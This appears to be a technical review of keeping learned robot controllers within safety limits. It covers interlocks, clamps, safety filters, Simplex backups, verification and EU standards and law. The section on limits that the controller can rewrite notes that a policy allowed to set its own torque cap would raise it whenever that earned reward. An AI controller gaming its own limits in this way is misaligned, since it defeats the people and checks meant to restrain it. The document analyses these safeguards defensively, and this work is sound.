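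Mensah and Kress-Gazit (2026), in *SPECOLA*, show that the wording of a rule matters a great deal. They simulated a robot turning on a stove and putting a pot on it, with a force limit of 140 N, which the 2016 contact specification allows for a clamped hand. One model succeeded in 49 of 50 runs and broke the limit in 42 of them. Another succeeded in all 50 and broke it in 47. Every time the limit was broken, one of the robot's fingers was pressing the stove button.

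The violations dropped to 15 and 12 under a rule that allowed up to 280 N if the force fell below 140 N within half a second. No person was near the simulated stove, so these figures do not measure injuries. They show that a policy can complete a task almost every time and still exceed a force limit that was never part of its training.

Simulated contact forces can also be wrong, because simulators smooth out short impacts. In a small trial on a real arm, Fan and colleagues checked only two kinds of rule and found violations in 4 of 26 successful runs.

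Huang, Chang and colleagues (2026), in *Intervention-Robust VLA*, tested collisions on a real arm. They trained two models on demonstrations in which obstacles stood beside the robot's path, then put an obstacle in the way. The arm hit it in all 80 runs. After training on demonstrations with more varied paths, one model avoided familiar obstacles in 80 per cent of runs and unfamiliar ones in 50 per cent. Surprisingly, demonstrations of going around obstacles gave lower figures, 65 and 35 per cent, but each test had only 20 runs, so the difference may be due to chance.

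Joint limits have received less attention than contact force. None of Fan and colleagues' eight rules covers how far a joint may turn. *Don't Run with Scissors* (2025), which studies the effects of shrinking these models by removing connections, does count joint-limit violations, recording one when a joint comes within 0.1 per cent of its mechanical limit. This catches joints that reach the end of their travel, but gives little warning of a policy that regularly moves joints close to their limits.

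### When an interlock changes the robot

An interlock can create conditions that were absent from the policy's training. If derating lowers a motor's torque limit, the same command no longer moves the leg in the same way. *Higher-Order Morphology Priors for Quadruped Reinforcement Learning Under Actuator Degradation* (You, Shamsi and colleagues, 2026) studied weakened motors, which have a similar effect, on a simulated four-legged Unitree Go1. The researchers trained policies with full torque, then cut the torque limit of two of the twelve joints to between zero and half its normal value. The robot stayed upright in every trial at full torque, but in 57 to 70 per cent of trials with the cuts, depending on the network's design.

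Most of these cuts removed at least three quarters of the torque, so mild derating would probably cause fewer falls. But thermal derating can be just as severe, as in the earlier scheme that left a motor only a fifth of its torque at 88 °C.

Training with weakened motors helps a robot stay upright when its motors lose torque. When You and colleagues included them in training, the robot stayed upright in 73 to 94 per cent of trials, even though the tests weakened pairs of joints that the training had not. But when all the motors worked normally, an ordinary network trained this way had about six times the speed error of one trained at full torque.

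The Go1 policies received no direct information about the torque limits. In *Learning Fault-Tolerant Locomotion with Adaptive Gait Timing*, Gravina, Rossini and colleagues (2026) trained a policy to infer a loss of motor power from recent sensor readings and to change the timing of its steps. They tested it on a 68 kg four-legged robot on flat ground. A heavy robot has less spare torque and can't recover by taking very fast steps as a small one can.

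Changing the robot's path can cause similar trouble. When Huang and colleagues added a safety filter that steered the arm away from obstacles, the collisions stopped, but one model's success rate fell from 30 to 5 per cent on one task and from 45 to 5 per cent on another. That model had collided in every run without the filter. With the filter, it rarely completed either task because the arm moved into positions that the demonstrations hardly covered. Its performance improved only after the team trained it on more varied paths.

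If a robot keeps stopping, its operators may be tempted to raise the trip point or bypass the interlock. *Safe Execution of RL Policies via Acceleration-based CBF-QP Constraint Enforcement* (Muraccioli, Cariou and colleagues, 2026) describes conditions in which this could happen. A Unitree H1 humanoid shut down when aggressive speed commands led its learned controller to break limits. There appears to be no published evidence of operators bypassing limits on robots with learned controllers, so the risk is plausible but its size is unknown. Users of the Therac-20 put up with fuses blowing several times a week, which shows only that people can get used to frequent trips.

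### Limits that the controller can rewrite

Retraining the Go2's policy for a new gait could undo the learned behaviour that kept its motors cool, but a shutdown temperature stored separately from the policy would stay at 86 °C.

A limit that the controller can change is not an interlock, even if it is a plain number that an engineer can read. Gravina and colleagues' policy outputs a stepping frequency as well as joint positions. If a designer let a policy output its own torque cap in the same way, the cap would become part of the learned behaviour it was meant to restrain, and training would raise it whenever a higher cap earned more reward.

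The problem is greatest for a robot that keeps learning while it works. *Gain Tuning Is Not What You Need* (2025), which develops a method for training a walking robot in the real world, reports that no technique had yet guaranteed near-zero violations of limits, especially during learning.

### What constrained training and verification can achieve

Constrained training can still greatly reduce violations. *Learning Safety-Constrained Whole-Body Loco-Manipulation for Lunar Surface Operations* (2026) describes a policy for a legged robot that moves around and handles objects. When the robot was trained without most of the constraints, it exceeded its knee torque limit 13.92 per cent of the time. Training with them reduced this to 0.006 per cent. The robot still exceeded its body speed limit 11.58 per cent of the time, so training that keeps a robot within one limit may not keep it within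 another.

The limits the designers classed as hard held in all 5,000 test episodes. At 95 per cent confidence, fewer than about one episode in 1,700 would break them under the same conditions. Even if each episode had lasted an hour, the result would only rule out violation rates above 6 × 10⁻⁴ per hour. The industrial robot standard allows a safety function at most 4.43 × 10⁻⁷ dangerous failures per hour, less than a thousandth of that rate.

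Results on real hardware can be much worse. Muraccioli and colleagues tested a policy on a real H1 robot after training it with trials that were randomly cut short when the robot broke a limit. The policy still caused about ten violations a second. But the training method matters. *Smoothness as a Constraint for Stable Humanoid Locomotion* (2026) compares this method with a newer one. In the recorded example, joint speeds repeatedly exceeded their limits with the older method but stayed within them with the newer one. Tightening the newer method's constraints reduced violations further but raised the speed error from 0.30 to 0.35 m/s.

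Vision-language-action models can also learn to act more safely. Fan and colleagues collected pairs of successful runs, one safe and one unsafe, and trained a model to prefer the safe one. On a set of tabletop tasks, the share of runs that broke no safety rules rose from 85 to about 91 per cent, averaged over three trainings, and the success rate barely fell.

Formal verification provides stronger evidence than a low violation rate because it calculates what a network can do for every input in a given range, instead of testing a sample. *Safety-Constrained Reinforcement Learning with Post-Training Reachability Verification for Robot Navigation* (2026) applies this to a trained navigation policy by calculating which positions the robot could reach.

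A network with a single unit shows how this works. Suppose it sets a robot's speed towards a wall by the formula

speed = max(0, 0.8 × distance − 0.2)

with the distance in metres and the speed in metres per second. If the distance is between 0.5 and 0.6 m, the speed must be between 0.20 and 0.28 m/s. In a tenth of a second the robot moves 2.0 to 2.8 cm, so it can't end up closer than 47.2 cm. This holds for every starting distance in the range, including those that nobody tested. Repeating the calculation shows where the robot could be after two steps, three steps and so on.

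The calculated range can become too wide to be useful. The 47.2 cm figure combines the shortest distance with the highest speed, which can't occur together, since a robot that starts at 50 cm moves only 2 cm and ends at 48 cm. After one step the calculated range is 10.8 cm wide, while the true range has shrunk to 9.2 cm. Over many steps and thousands of units, such errors can grow until the calculation can no longer rule out a collision, even if the robot would never have one. More exact methods keep track of which values can occur together, but they need far more computing as the network grows. Verification is therefore most practical for small networks with few inputs, and far from feasible for a model with billions of adjustable numbers and camera images as input.

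If a proof succeeds, the learned controller has a limit, but only under the proof's assumptions. The proof covers one fixed version of the network, a stated range of starting conditions and a mathematical model of the robot. Retraining the network invalidates the proof, as does a worn brake or faulty distance sensor that the model leaves out.

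## Combining a learned controller with fixed limits

Engineers can put other fixed rules between a learned policy and the thermal shutdown to change or temporarily replace the policy's commands before a shutdown is needed.

### Clamps

A clamp cuts any command above a set value back to that value. In *Dexterous In-Hand Object Pose Reaching with Learned Safety Filters* (2026), Chuang, Shah and colleagues use several clamps on a learned policy for a robot hand with 16 joints. The policy outputs a number for each joint 20 times a second. The software limits this number to between −1 and 1, so the joint's target position can move by at most 0.09 radians per step, or 1.8 radians a second. The software also keeps the target within the joint's range of travel and within 0.3 radians of its actual position.

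The 0.3-radian clamp also limits force, because a position controller pushes harder the further a joint is from its target. In the earlier example of a leg stuck half a radian from its target, the clamp would reduce the torque from 20 to 12 N m and the heat in a Go2 motor from 198 to 71 W.

A clamp needs no model of the robot, but a constant limit suits only some conditions. A cold Go2 motor can produce 12 N m for many minutes, while one at 85 °C would soon shut down at that torque.

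The permitted value can instead depend on a measurement. *A Modular Dual-Arm Apple Harvesting Robot with Enhanced Field Performance* (2026) describes a fruit-picking robot whose joints slow down near the end of their travel. The maximum speed in radians per second is five times the remaining distance in radians, so a joint 0.1 radians from its limit may approach it at 0.5 radians per second, and one 0.01 radians away at only 0.05. This is a control barrier function, but because each joint has its own limit, the computer only has to clip each joint's speed separately.

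### Safety filters

A limit that involves several commands at once takes more calculation. Many safety filters look for the permitted command closest to the one the policy chose:

minimise |command − policy's command|², subject to the limit

Suppose a policy commands a robot to drive forward at 1 m/s, and a wall runs diagonally across its path at 45 degrees. The robot is approaching the wall at 0.71 m/s, but the limit at this distance is 0.3 m/s. To meet the limit by braking alone, the robot would have to slow to 0.42 m/s. The nearest permitted command is 0.71 m/s forward and 0.29 m/s sideways, so the robot veers along the wall and loses less speed than it would by braking.

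Some filters simulate the robot's next movements before they intervene. Shirwatkar, Sanokowski and colleagues built one in *Shield-Loco* (2026) for a Go2 whose learned gait takes footholds as input. The filter simulates the next five footsteps. If the simulated robot hits something, the filter tries hundreds of variations and picks safer footholds close to the original ones.

### A temperature filter for the Go2

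The barrier condition that Müller and colleagues used as a reward can also serve as a filter on every torque command. Take a Go2 thigh motor at 80 °C in still air at 25 °C, with a limit of 86 °C and γ = 0.01 per second:

permitted warming = 0.01 × (86 − 80) = 0.06 °C per second

net heating = 421 J/K × 0.06 = 25 W

The motor also loses about 10 W to the room, so it can produce 35 W of heat in total. At 0.494 W per (N m)², the torque cap is:

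torque cap = √(35/0.494) ≈ 8.4 N m

The filter passes any smaller torque unchanged and reduces a larger one to the cap. The same calculation at other temperatures gives:

| Motor temperature | Permitted warming per second | Torque cap |
|---|---|---|
| 60 °C | 0.26 °C | 15.3 N m |
| 70 °C | 0.16 °C | 12.4 N m |
| 80 °C | 0.06 °C | 8.4 N m |
| 84 °C | 0.02 °C | 6.2 N m |
| 86 °C | 0 | 4.7 N m |

These caps are too high because the calculation leaves out several sources of heat that Ségas and colleagues measured. At 80 °C the copper's resistance is 22 per cent higher than at 25 °C, which lowers the 8.4 N m cap to 7.7 N m. The motor's idle power of 1.9 W lowers it to 7.4 N m, and a calf motor 10 °C hotter than the thigh motor lowers it to 7.1 N m. Friction adds about a quarter of a watt for each radian per second of joint speed. Moving air cools the motors, and a front-leg motor loses about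 5 W more when the robot walks at 1 m/s. A designer can include all these effects by using the 13-node model, or allow for them with a larger margin.

### When balance needs more torque than the cap allows

Suppose the thigh joint needs a steady torque of 10 N m to carry the robot up a staircase. By the simple calculation, the torque cap falls below 10 N m at about 76 °C. The leg then gives way, although the motor is undamaged and still ten degrees below its shutdown temperature.

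A larger γ only postpones this. With γ = 0.1, the cap stays above 10 N m until about 85 °C, then drops to 4.7 N m within the last degree. At the limit, the motor can produce only as much heat as it sheds, whatever γ is.

The filter therefore has to act before the robot depends on the torque. With idle power and the higher resistance included, a thigh motor that starts at 70 °C can hold 10 N m for about two minutes before it reaches 86 °C, while one that starts at 82 °C can hold it for about half a minute. A robot facing a one-minute climb could start with the motor at 70 °C, but at 82 °C it should rest at the bottom first.

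On flat ground the filter could lower the commanded speed instead of the torque. Ségas and colleagues plan to add such a governor to the Go2 that uses their thermal model's predictions. Under a heavy load, the robot may have to rest instead, and its resting posture matters. *Thermal Recovery of Multi-Limbed Robots with Electric Actuators* (2019), a study of the humanoid Valkyrie, points out that the posture with the least total effort may still load the one motor that is too hot.

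### Handing over to a backup controller

Runtime assurance switches from the learned controller to a backup when the robot approaches a state from which it might not recover. The best-known form is the Simplex architecture, which, according to *Synergistic Simplex* (2026), pairs an unverified high-performance controller with a simple backup that engineers can verify. A monitor switches between them. Engineers originally used Simplex to try out new controllers on safety-critical systems.

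Nesti, Salamini and colleagues (2025), in *The Use of the Simplex Architecture to Enhance Safety*, applied this architecture to a pendulum that a motor balances upright. A small neural network normally does the balancing, and the backup is a standard controller with four fixed numbers. Every two milliseconds, the monitor calculates an instability index from the pendulum's angles and speeds. The index is 0 when the pendulum is upright and still. When the index is below 1, the backup should always be able to recover.

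The monitor switches to the backup when the index reaches 1 and returns control to the network only when the index falls below 0.1. This hysteresis keeps the two controllers from alternating rapidly. When someone pushed the pendulum hard, the network drove it towards instability. The backup then took over and steadied it.

The monitor also switches if the network's output is late. A command was due every 4 milliseconds, and in 10,000 measurements a full cycle through the network took between 0.29 and 3.98 milliseconds. An average response time would not show how close the slowest cycle came to the deadline.

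The design has two weaknesses. The monitor checks only the pendulum's current state, so a single bad command could in principle carry it past recovery before the next check. Nesti and colleagues left out the prediction that would prevent this, partly because their estimate of the recoverable region was cautious and the problem never occurred in their tests. The network and the backup also run on the same chip. Their separate operating systems protect the backup from a software crash or an intruder in the network's system, but not from a chip failure.

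Simplex also depends on knowing which states the backup can recover from. According to *Context-dependent Runtime Construction of Safe Regions of Attraction from Design-Time Identification* (2026), calculating this region in advance makes it overly cautious, while calculating it as the robot moves may overload a small computer. The paper proposes doing part of the calculation in advance and choosing among several backups. In three runs, the machine stayed within 1 m of its path, with about one intervention per run, none much longer than a second.

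Simplex lets engineers verify the backup without verifying the network. *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* (2026) recommends it for learned systems too complex to verify completely. Simplex suits a wheeled robot, whose backup may only have to brake. It is much harder to apply to a humanoid, because any backup has to balance, and the stopping controller tested on the G1 was itself a learned policy.

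### The final trip

Below all these layers, a hardware trip can still cut the power if the software fails. The layers' limits need some margin between them. In the torque-cap example, the filter's limit of 86 °C is also the Go2's shutdown temperature. A motor working steadily at the cap would gradually heat up to that temperature, and a small sensor error could then shut the robot down.

Setting the filter's limit at 82 °C leaves room for such errors, but it lowers the torque cap at 80 °C from 8.4 to 6.1 N m. The trip also needs its own sensor, or one faulty reading could disable both layers.

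With this spacing, every trip shows that an earlier layer has failed or that its model was wrong.

### What a filter's guarantee rests on

Papers on safety filters often prove that a robot will never cross a limit, but the proof requires that some permitted command always exists. Kim (2026), in *Is Your Safe Controller Actually Safe?*, argues that many presentations assume this without checking it against what the motors can do. The robot is then guaranteed to stay within the limit only if some command the motors can carry out would keep it there.

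The Go2 filter shows how the requirement can fail. If a motor somehow reaches 90 °C, the condition requires it to cool by 0.04 °C a second, so it must lose 17 W more than it produces. With zero torque, it loses only about 10 W. No command satisfies the condition above roughly 88 °C. Qian and colleagues, like Müller and colleagues, chose γ for their reward so that a hot motor with zero torque could still meet it. A filter designer has to check the same thing, and also whether the robot can stand with zero torque in that motor.

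In *Embedding ISO 10218 Safety Compliance in Robots via Control Barrier Functions*, Parma, Tonola and colleagues (2026) encountered the problem with an ordinary programmed arm. Their filter predicts how close the arm and a person will come if the arm brakes, and is designed to keep that distance above 25 cm. If no command can achieve this, the arm brakes as hard as it can. In a test with a real person, the predicted distance sometimes fell below the limit while the arm was still moving towards them, because the person approached quickly and the arm could not reverse at once. The paper concludes that the method "mathematically guarantees safety", but the proof applies only while the arm can accelerate as much as the filter requires.

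The filter made the arm more productive. In a simulation of just over four hours, the arm completed 41 laps of its task with a conventional speed limiter. It completed 789 with the filter in a controller that could also slow the arm and let it leave its path slightly, though it missed about 7 per cent of its waypoints.

A guarantee also depends on the model of the robot and its surroundings. Many filters assume that an arm moves at the speed the software commands. *VLPSA* (2026) reports that, in simulation, contact with an object can make this assumption false, and the resulting error can push the arm further into the object. Shirwatkar and colleagues assume that the filter knows the position and shape of every obstacle, and offer no formal guarantee.

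Their simulations also show that more calculation can make a filter worse. Increasing the search in one version of the filter from three rounds to six raised the planning time from about 0.26 to 0.64 seconds. The robot had moved on by the time the plan was ready, so the average number of time steps in which it touched an obstacle rose from 29 to 46.

Some guarantees are statistical. *X-Safe* (Beaudin, Krasowski and colleagues, 2026) builds a region of permitted joint positions around an arm's current position. The software tests 1,024 random positions in a simulator, removes parts of the region where the arm collides, and repeats until the tests show with 99.5 per cent confidence that no more than 2 per cent of the region is unsafe. This bounds the risk only for a position picked at random from the region, and a policy may steer the arm towards an obstacle, so the filter also tests extra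 positions around the intended path.

### Filters on real robots

Beaudin and colleagues tested their filter on an arm that had learned a pick-and-place task from 100 demonstrations. They put a cylinder, which had not appeared in the demonstrations, in the arm's usual path. Chuang and colleagues tested a learned filter that adds small corrections to keep a robot hand from dropping things. The hand attempted 1,200 goals in each condition. In *Latent Safety Filtering for Humanoid Locomotion Using Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability* (2026), another learned filter steers a G1 humanoid around a bin between the robot and its destination.

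| Robot | Failures without filter | Failures with filter | Success without filter | Success with filter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Arm | 25 collisions in 25 runs | 0 in 25 | 13 of 25 | 11 of 25 |
| Hand, motion-capture tracking | 16 drops | 4 drops | 95.2% | 91.5% |
| Hand, wrist camera | 88 drops | 46 drops | 71.8% | 66.7% |
| G1, laser scanner and camera | 10 collisions in 10 runs | 1 in 10 | 0 of 10 | 8 of 10 |
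| G1, camera only | 10 collisions in 10 runs | 5 in 10 | 0 of 10 | 4 of 10 |

The arm's result is the most striking, but 25 runs without a collision are compatible with a true collision rate of up to 11 per cent, at 95 per cent confidence. The arm succeeded in two fewer runs, which could be chance. The slowdown is clearer, since successful runs took 97 seconds on average instead of 54. Most of the remaining failures came from a loop in which the policy moved the arm towards the obstacle and the filter moved it away again.

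A filter's fallback response, which it uses when it finds no safe command, can greatly affect how often a robot completes its task. In simulation, Beaudin and colleagues' filter normally responds by moving the arm towards the middle of the permitted region, and the arm succeeded in 66 per cent of trials, compared with 73 per cent without a filter. When the filter instead stopped the arm, success fell to 44 per cent because the arm got stuck beside obstacles. Yet the filter used its fallback response in only about 4 per cent of time steps.

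The filters on the hand and the G1 are neural networks, so they are learned safety behaviour rather than fixed limits. They can fail for the same reasons as the policies they correct. With the wrist camera, the hand dropped a wineglass 51 times without the filter and 40 times with it. The G1's filter learned to treat anything closer than 1 m as unsafe, but even with both sensors the robot came within 68 cm of the bin on average. Chuang and colleagues pass the learned corrections through the same fixed clamps as the original commands, so a bad correction can't make a joint exceed its speed limit.

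The G1 results also depended heavily on the sensors. Before the team retrained the filters on 157 recordings from the real robot, the robot hit the bin in eight of ten runs with the camera-only filter and two of ten with the filter that used both sensors.

### Training the policy with its filter

Training a policy with its filter in place can recover some of the performance lost to the filter. In *SAGE* (2026), simulated robots carry a load together. Adding a filter to a trained policy reduced steps with collisions from 127.5 to 1.9 per thousand, but the success rate fell from 67.3 to 59.3 per cent. With a training method designed around the filter, the success rate rose to 71.0 per cent and steps with collisions fell to 0.5 per thousand.

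*Model-Informed Safe Reinforcement Learning for Bipedal Locomotion via Step-to-Step Prediction* (2026) tests a safety filter and a safety reward, separately and together, on a two-legged robot with a limit on the sideways spacing of its feet. Violations are scored relative to a policy with neither, which scores 1.0. The filter alone reduced the score to 0.23 and the safety reward alone reduced it to 0.13. There were no violations when both were used.

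Some teams train with a filter so that the robot can manage without one. *CBF-RL* (2025) explains that noisy position estimates make filters hard to use on real robots. But if the designer then removes the filter, the robot's safety depends only on what it has learned.

Adding a safety filter without retraining the model doesn't always reduce task success much. *Multi-Link Safety Filtering for VLA Policies Around Moving Hazards* (2026) reports that a filter on vision-language-action models cut the share of runs with collisions from 65.6 to 27.3 per cent and lowered the success rate only from 62.9 to 61.4 per cent. That collision rate would still be far too high for robots working near people.

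### Predicting a safety layer without replacing it

A neural network can also help a robot work within a fixed limit by learning when the limit will take effect. Faroni, Spanò and colleagues studied a robot arm that slows down in steps as a person approaches (*On Using Neural Networks to Learn Safety Speed Reduction in Human-Robot Collaboration*, 2025). In their packaging trial, the arm ran at full speed when the person was more than 1.6 m away, slowed to 75, 50 and then 25 per cent of full speed as the person came closer, and stopped when the person was within 0.6 m.

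These slowdowns make it hard to plan how long a job will take. The thresholds also vary between factories, because each installer sets them after a risk assessment. Faroni and colleagues therefore trained a network to predict the arm's speed from where the arm and the person were and where each was heading. They trained it on recordings and did not give it the thresholds.

In 1,000 simulated runs, a network predicting the current speed had a typical error of about 2 per cent of full speed when given the person's exact position, and 4 per cent with position errors of around 5 cm. In the packaging trial, Faroni and colleagues recorded 90 minutes of work and predicted the average speed over the next 14 or 19 seconds. They report accurate predictions, but the trial covered one workplace, and the worker had to press a button to indicate the next task.

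The network sends no commands to the safety layer. If it predicts full speed and the person steps closer, the safety layer still slows the arm, and the only consequence is that the job finishes late. The team plans to use the predictions to choose tasks that keep the arm away from the person. A walking robot could similarly learn to predict when its torque cap will take effect and choose a flatter route, while the cap stays fixed.

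### A learned optimiser inside operators' limits

In 2018, Google used a similar division of work on a much larger scale to cool its data centres. Two years earlier, its AI company DeepMind had built a system that recommended settings for human operators to apply, but the 2018 version applied them itself. Every five minutes, neural networks used readings from thousands of sensors to predict how different settings would affect energy use, and the system chose the ones that would use the least energy within its safety limits.

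The operators set those limits. The software discarded any setting whose effect it could not predict with enough confidence, then checked the rest against the operators' limits. The data centre's local control system checked the chosen settings against its own limits before applying them. Operators could switch off the learned system at any time, and the conventional rules would then take over, much as in the Simplex architecture.

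DeepMind reported that energy savings grew from 12 to about 30 per cent over the first nine months. It had deliberately kept the system within a narrower range than the equipment allowed, accepting that this would limit the savings. These are the company's own figures for its own buildings. A data centre is also an easy place to try such a system, because it warms slowly enough for a five-minute control cycle and, unlike some robots, can't fall over when the conventional controls take over.

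In 2022 DeepMind and Google described trials at two other commercial sites with Trane, a company that makes building controls. The learned controller saved about 9 per cent of the energy at one site and 13 per cent at the other. The team listed staying within the sites' limits as one of the main difficulties.

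## What standards and law require when a safety function is learned

The established functional safety standards, written for relays, circuits and ordinary programs, did not cover trained networks at the start of 2024, and some banned them from safety functions. ISO/IEC's *Artificial intelligence — Functional safety and AI systems* (2024), known as TR 5469, describes how engineers might deal with such networks. It is a technical report, so it contains no requirements against which anyone could certify a robot.

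TR 5469 separates three cases. A network may be part of the safety function, as when it recognises a person in a camera image and stops an arm. A conventional safety function may guard equipment that AI controls, as the thermal shutdown does on a Go2 with a learned gait. Or engineers may use AI to design a safety function, for example to choose a trip point from thousands of recorded runs.

### Usage levels and technology classes

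The Bureau of Indian Standards adopted the report unchanged as *Artificial Intelligence — Functional Safety and AI Systems* (2024). The report includes an example scheme that rates AI by its role and by how well engineers can check it. The last column of the table applies the roles to robots.

| Usage level | Role of the AI | Example |
|---|---|---|
| A1 | Part of the safety system, can make decisions automatically | Network that stops an arm when it recognises a person |
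| A2 | Part of the safety system, makes no automatic decisions | Network that looks for faults in a temperature sensor |
| B1, B2 | Used only while engineers develop the safety system | Tool that proposes a trip point |
| C | Outside the safety function, but affects it indirectly | Policy that changes how often a thermal shutdown has to act |
| D | Outside the safety function and separated well enough not to affect it | Speech software on its own computer |

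The scheme also has three technology classes. Engineers can develop and check a class I component with existing standards. For class II, existing standards cover only part of the work, but additional methods can cover the rest. For class III, no known methods reduce the risk enough.

One robot can contain components from several classes. The software library that carries out a network's arithmetic may be class I, while a deep network is more likely to be class II or III. A simple formula can be class I even if training produced its numbers, as long as engineers can analyse and verify them.

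At levels A to C, the AI may learn only during development, and the scheme has no solution for class III. At level D, existing standards are enough for every class, and the AI may keep learning while the robot works.

### The evidence for each case

Engineers normally prevent design faults by writing a specification and tracing each requirement into the program. When a network is part of the safety function, its training data defines much of the behaviour that a specification normally would, so the evidence has to cover the data too. TR 5469 divides the process into collecting data, training the network and running it. For each stage, engineers choose the properties they need, the methods for achieving them and the criteria for accepting the result. They then combine these into an argument that the remaining risk is tolerable.

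Testing a network that detects people takes a large database, whose size depends on the target failure rate and the confidence required. At 95 per cent confidence, the calculation is:

tests needed without a miss ≈ 3 / highest acceptable miss rate

To show that the network misses no more than one person in 10,000, engineers need about 30,000 independent tests without a miss. A thousand frames from a video of one worker do not count as a thousand independent tests. Simulation can supply more cases, but engineers have to validate the simulator against real measurements. They also have to watch for changes after the sale, such as work clothes that were absent from the training data.

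When a conventional function guards the AI, most of the evidence concerns that function. An assessor can test a thermal shutdown at its trip point, calculate its failure rate and check that the policy cannot interfere with it, all without understanding the network. The company can also retrain the policy without repeating the assessment, as long as the shutdown can handle the fastest heating the hardware allows. This makes the second case the easiest of the three to certify for a complex network.

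TR 5469 warns that simple limits can restrict an AI component so much that it merely imitates the limiter and loses its benefit. A human supervisor can also add risks. In the report's example, a driver who hasn't noticed black ice wonders why an automated car is driving so cautiously and takes over.

When AI is used only as a design tool, the evidence required depends on what the tool produces. If it outputs a trip point of 84 °C, an engineer can check that number against the motor's heating rate and test the finished interlock without knowing how the tool calculated it. If it produces a network that runs inside the safety function, the engineer needs the same evidence as for any other learned safety function. Tools that check other work also need scrutiny, because a faulty one could pass a dangerous program.

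ISO and IEC are turning the report into a technical specification, TS 22440, which can contain requirements. According to *Artificial intelligence*, a project page from the German standards body DIN, Part 1 sets requirements for the same three cases, for use alongside existing functional safety standards. Part 2 is guidance, according to *New Work Item Proposal* from the British standards body BSI. ISO/IEC's *Artificial intelligence — Functional safety and AI systems — Part 3* will give examples of application and was still a committee draft when its comment period closed on 11 April 2026.

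### Outside assessment under the Machinery Regulation

The European Union's Machinery Regulation, *Regulation (EU) 2023/1230* (2023), also determines who must check the evidence. It applies from 20 January 2027 and excludes military machines and those built for temporary research use in laboratories. Manufacturers can themselves assess most of the machines it covers.

The European Parliament's *Regulation on machinery products* (2023) requires a third-party assessment for six categories of product. Four are mechanical, such as vehicle lifts. The other two cover safety components and built-in systems that use machine learning to perform safety functions and have "fully or partially self-evolving behaviour". For a built-in system, the assessment covers only that system and not the whole machine.

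A category belongs on this list if it presents a serious risk and meets at least one further condition. Two of the possible conditions fit learned safety functions well: a lack of harmonised standards (standards the EU accepts as a way to meet the law's requirements) and uncertainty about how to assess the risks of a new technology.

Manufacturers of machines on a second list can avoid outside assessment if they fully apply harmonised standards that cover all the relevant requirements. Manufacturers of machines on the first list do not have this option, according to the minutes of the European Commission's *10th meeting of the Commission Expert Group on Machinery* (2026).

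### Whether a frozen network is "self-evolving"

The Machinery Regulation does not define "self-evolving", so it is unclear whether the term covers a network that stops learning before the robot goes on sale. The thermal policies for the Go2 and the A1 are such networks.

The testing company Intertek (2025) argues that frozen networks do count, including those trained by reinforcement learning, because in its view the risk comes from learned behaviour, regardless of when the learning took place. Intertek sells AI assurance and would gain business from a broad reading, but its argument has some merit because missing standards and uncertain risk assessments are problems for frozen networks too.

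The wording of the law favours a narrower reading of "self-evolving". Both categories already require machine learning, so the term would add nothing if it applied to every trained network. The rules on risk assessment, which IBF Solutions quotes, refer to hazards that might arise during a machine's lifecycle from an "intended evolution" of its behaviour. The preamble describes advanced machinery that can learn to perform new actions. A frozen network does not evolve its behaviour or learn new actions after it is sold.

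The Commission is preparing a guide that could clarify the term. IBF Solutions' *Guide to application of the Machinery Regulation (EU) 2023/1230* reports that the Commission's expert group endorsed four chapters of that guide on 5 November 2026, but that its editors had not fully agreed on the draft about AI-supported safety functions. The Commission's guide will not be binding. When the expert group discussed an unclear rule on seat belts, member states pointed out that courts would follow the legal text.

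### The dispute over the interval until 2028

The AI Act, the EU's general law on artificial intelligence, sets requirements for high-risk systems, including data quality, documentation, human oversight and the reporting of serious incidents. These requirements were due to apply to machinery alongside the Machinery Regulation, but *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), in force since 27 July 2026, ended their direct application to machinery. The European Commission must instead add the relevant ones to the Machinery Regulation through delegated acts, which it adopts under powers granted by Parliament and the member states' governments. The delegated acts must apply by 2 August 2028.

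Legislators wanted to end an overlap between the two laws. *Machinery Regulation 2023/1230* (2026), by EUROGIP, a French body that follows occupational risks in Europe, explains that a manufacturer should no longer need separate assessments for an AI safety component and the complete machine.

The European Trade Union Confederation objects in Social Europe that the change leaves workers without AI-specific protection in the meantime. It describes a forklift that does not brake because its AI fails to recognise a colleague, with no record to show why. Until machinery has its own AI standards, manufacturers may rely on those developed under the AI Act. But the unions point out that standards can only explain how to meet existing legal duties.

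The gap is smaller than it appears from this objection. The same amendment postponed the AI Act's high-risk rules for AI in regulated products to 2 August 2028, so forklift drivers would have had to wait until then for those protections even if machinery had stayed under the Act. Under the original timetable, all of the Act's rules would have applied by August 2027. Workers therefore lose at least a year of protection because of the postponement, not the transfer. The transfer itself will leave them less protected only if the delegated acts are late or weaker than the AI Act. The unions fear this too, and nobody can rule it out until the Commission publishes the text.

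Manufacturers still have duties in the interval, because the Machinery Regulation's general safety requirements and rules on outside assessment apply from January 2027. To avoid liability, the lawyers Ahmadi and Haas (2026) advise, manufacturers should take account of the current state of science and technology in their risk assessments, even without harmonised standards.

Few machines may be affected for now. The UK government expects relatively few to count as high-risk, according to a memorandum included in the Department for the Economy's *Published Replacement EU Act Assessment of Impact* (2026) because the Machinery Regulation applies in Northern Ireland. To count as high-risk, a machine must use AI as a safety component and belong to one of the categories listed for third-party assessment, so the estimate depends partly on what "self-evolving" means.

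### Robots that must balance

A safety function that cuts power is hard to certify on a legged robot because the robot may fall. ISO 10218 does not address the risks of a robot that moves around, and BSI notes that the standard for driverless industrial trucks excludes machines that need active control to stay upright.

ISO 25785-1, *Robotics — Safety requirements for dynamically stable industrial mobile robots*, is meant to cover both legged and wheeled robots of this kind. In mid-2026 it was a committee draft open for comment, so its requirements could still change. DIN lists a European version, begun in January 2026.

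The draft covers all significant hazards in intended use, so the final text will have to address falls after a loss of power. It applies only to workplaces that exclude or restrict the public. It excludes robots whose speed and direction are controlled solely by an operator, as well as the hazards of extreme climates and freezers. The standard would cover a Go2 that patrols a factory by itself, but not the effects of cold on the robot's battery in a frozen-food warehouse.

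### Three designs classified

Suppose a company sells a four-legged inspection robot to European factories, and an overheated motor could start a fire. The company is considering three designs for the robot's thermal protection.

| Design | Case in TR 5469 | Usage level | Main evidence | Outside assessment because of learning? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed cut-off, ordinary controller | None, no AI | None | Trip tests, failure rate | No |
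| Thermal-aware policy with the cut-off behind it | Conventional function guarding AI | C or D | Trip tests, failure rate, separation from the policy | No, if the policy performs no safety function |
| Thermal-aware policy alone | AI inside the safety function | A1 | Training data, large-scale tests, overall safety argument | Yes if it keeps learning, disputed if frozen |

On a strict reading, the policy with a cut-off behind it is at level C because it changes how often the cut-off has to act, which TR 5469 gives as an example of level C. The scheme offers no way to proceed at that level if the policy is in class III. The company can argue for level D by separating the policy from the cut-off and not counting it as a safety measure.

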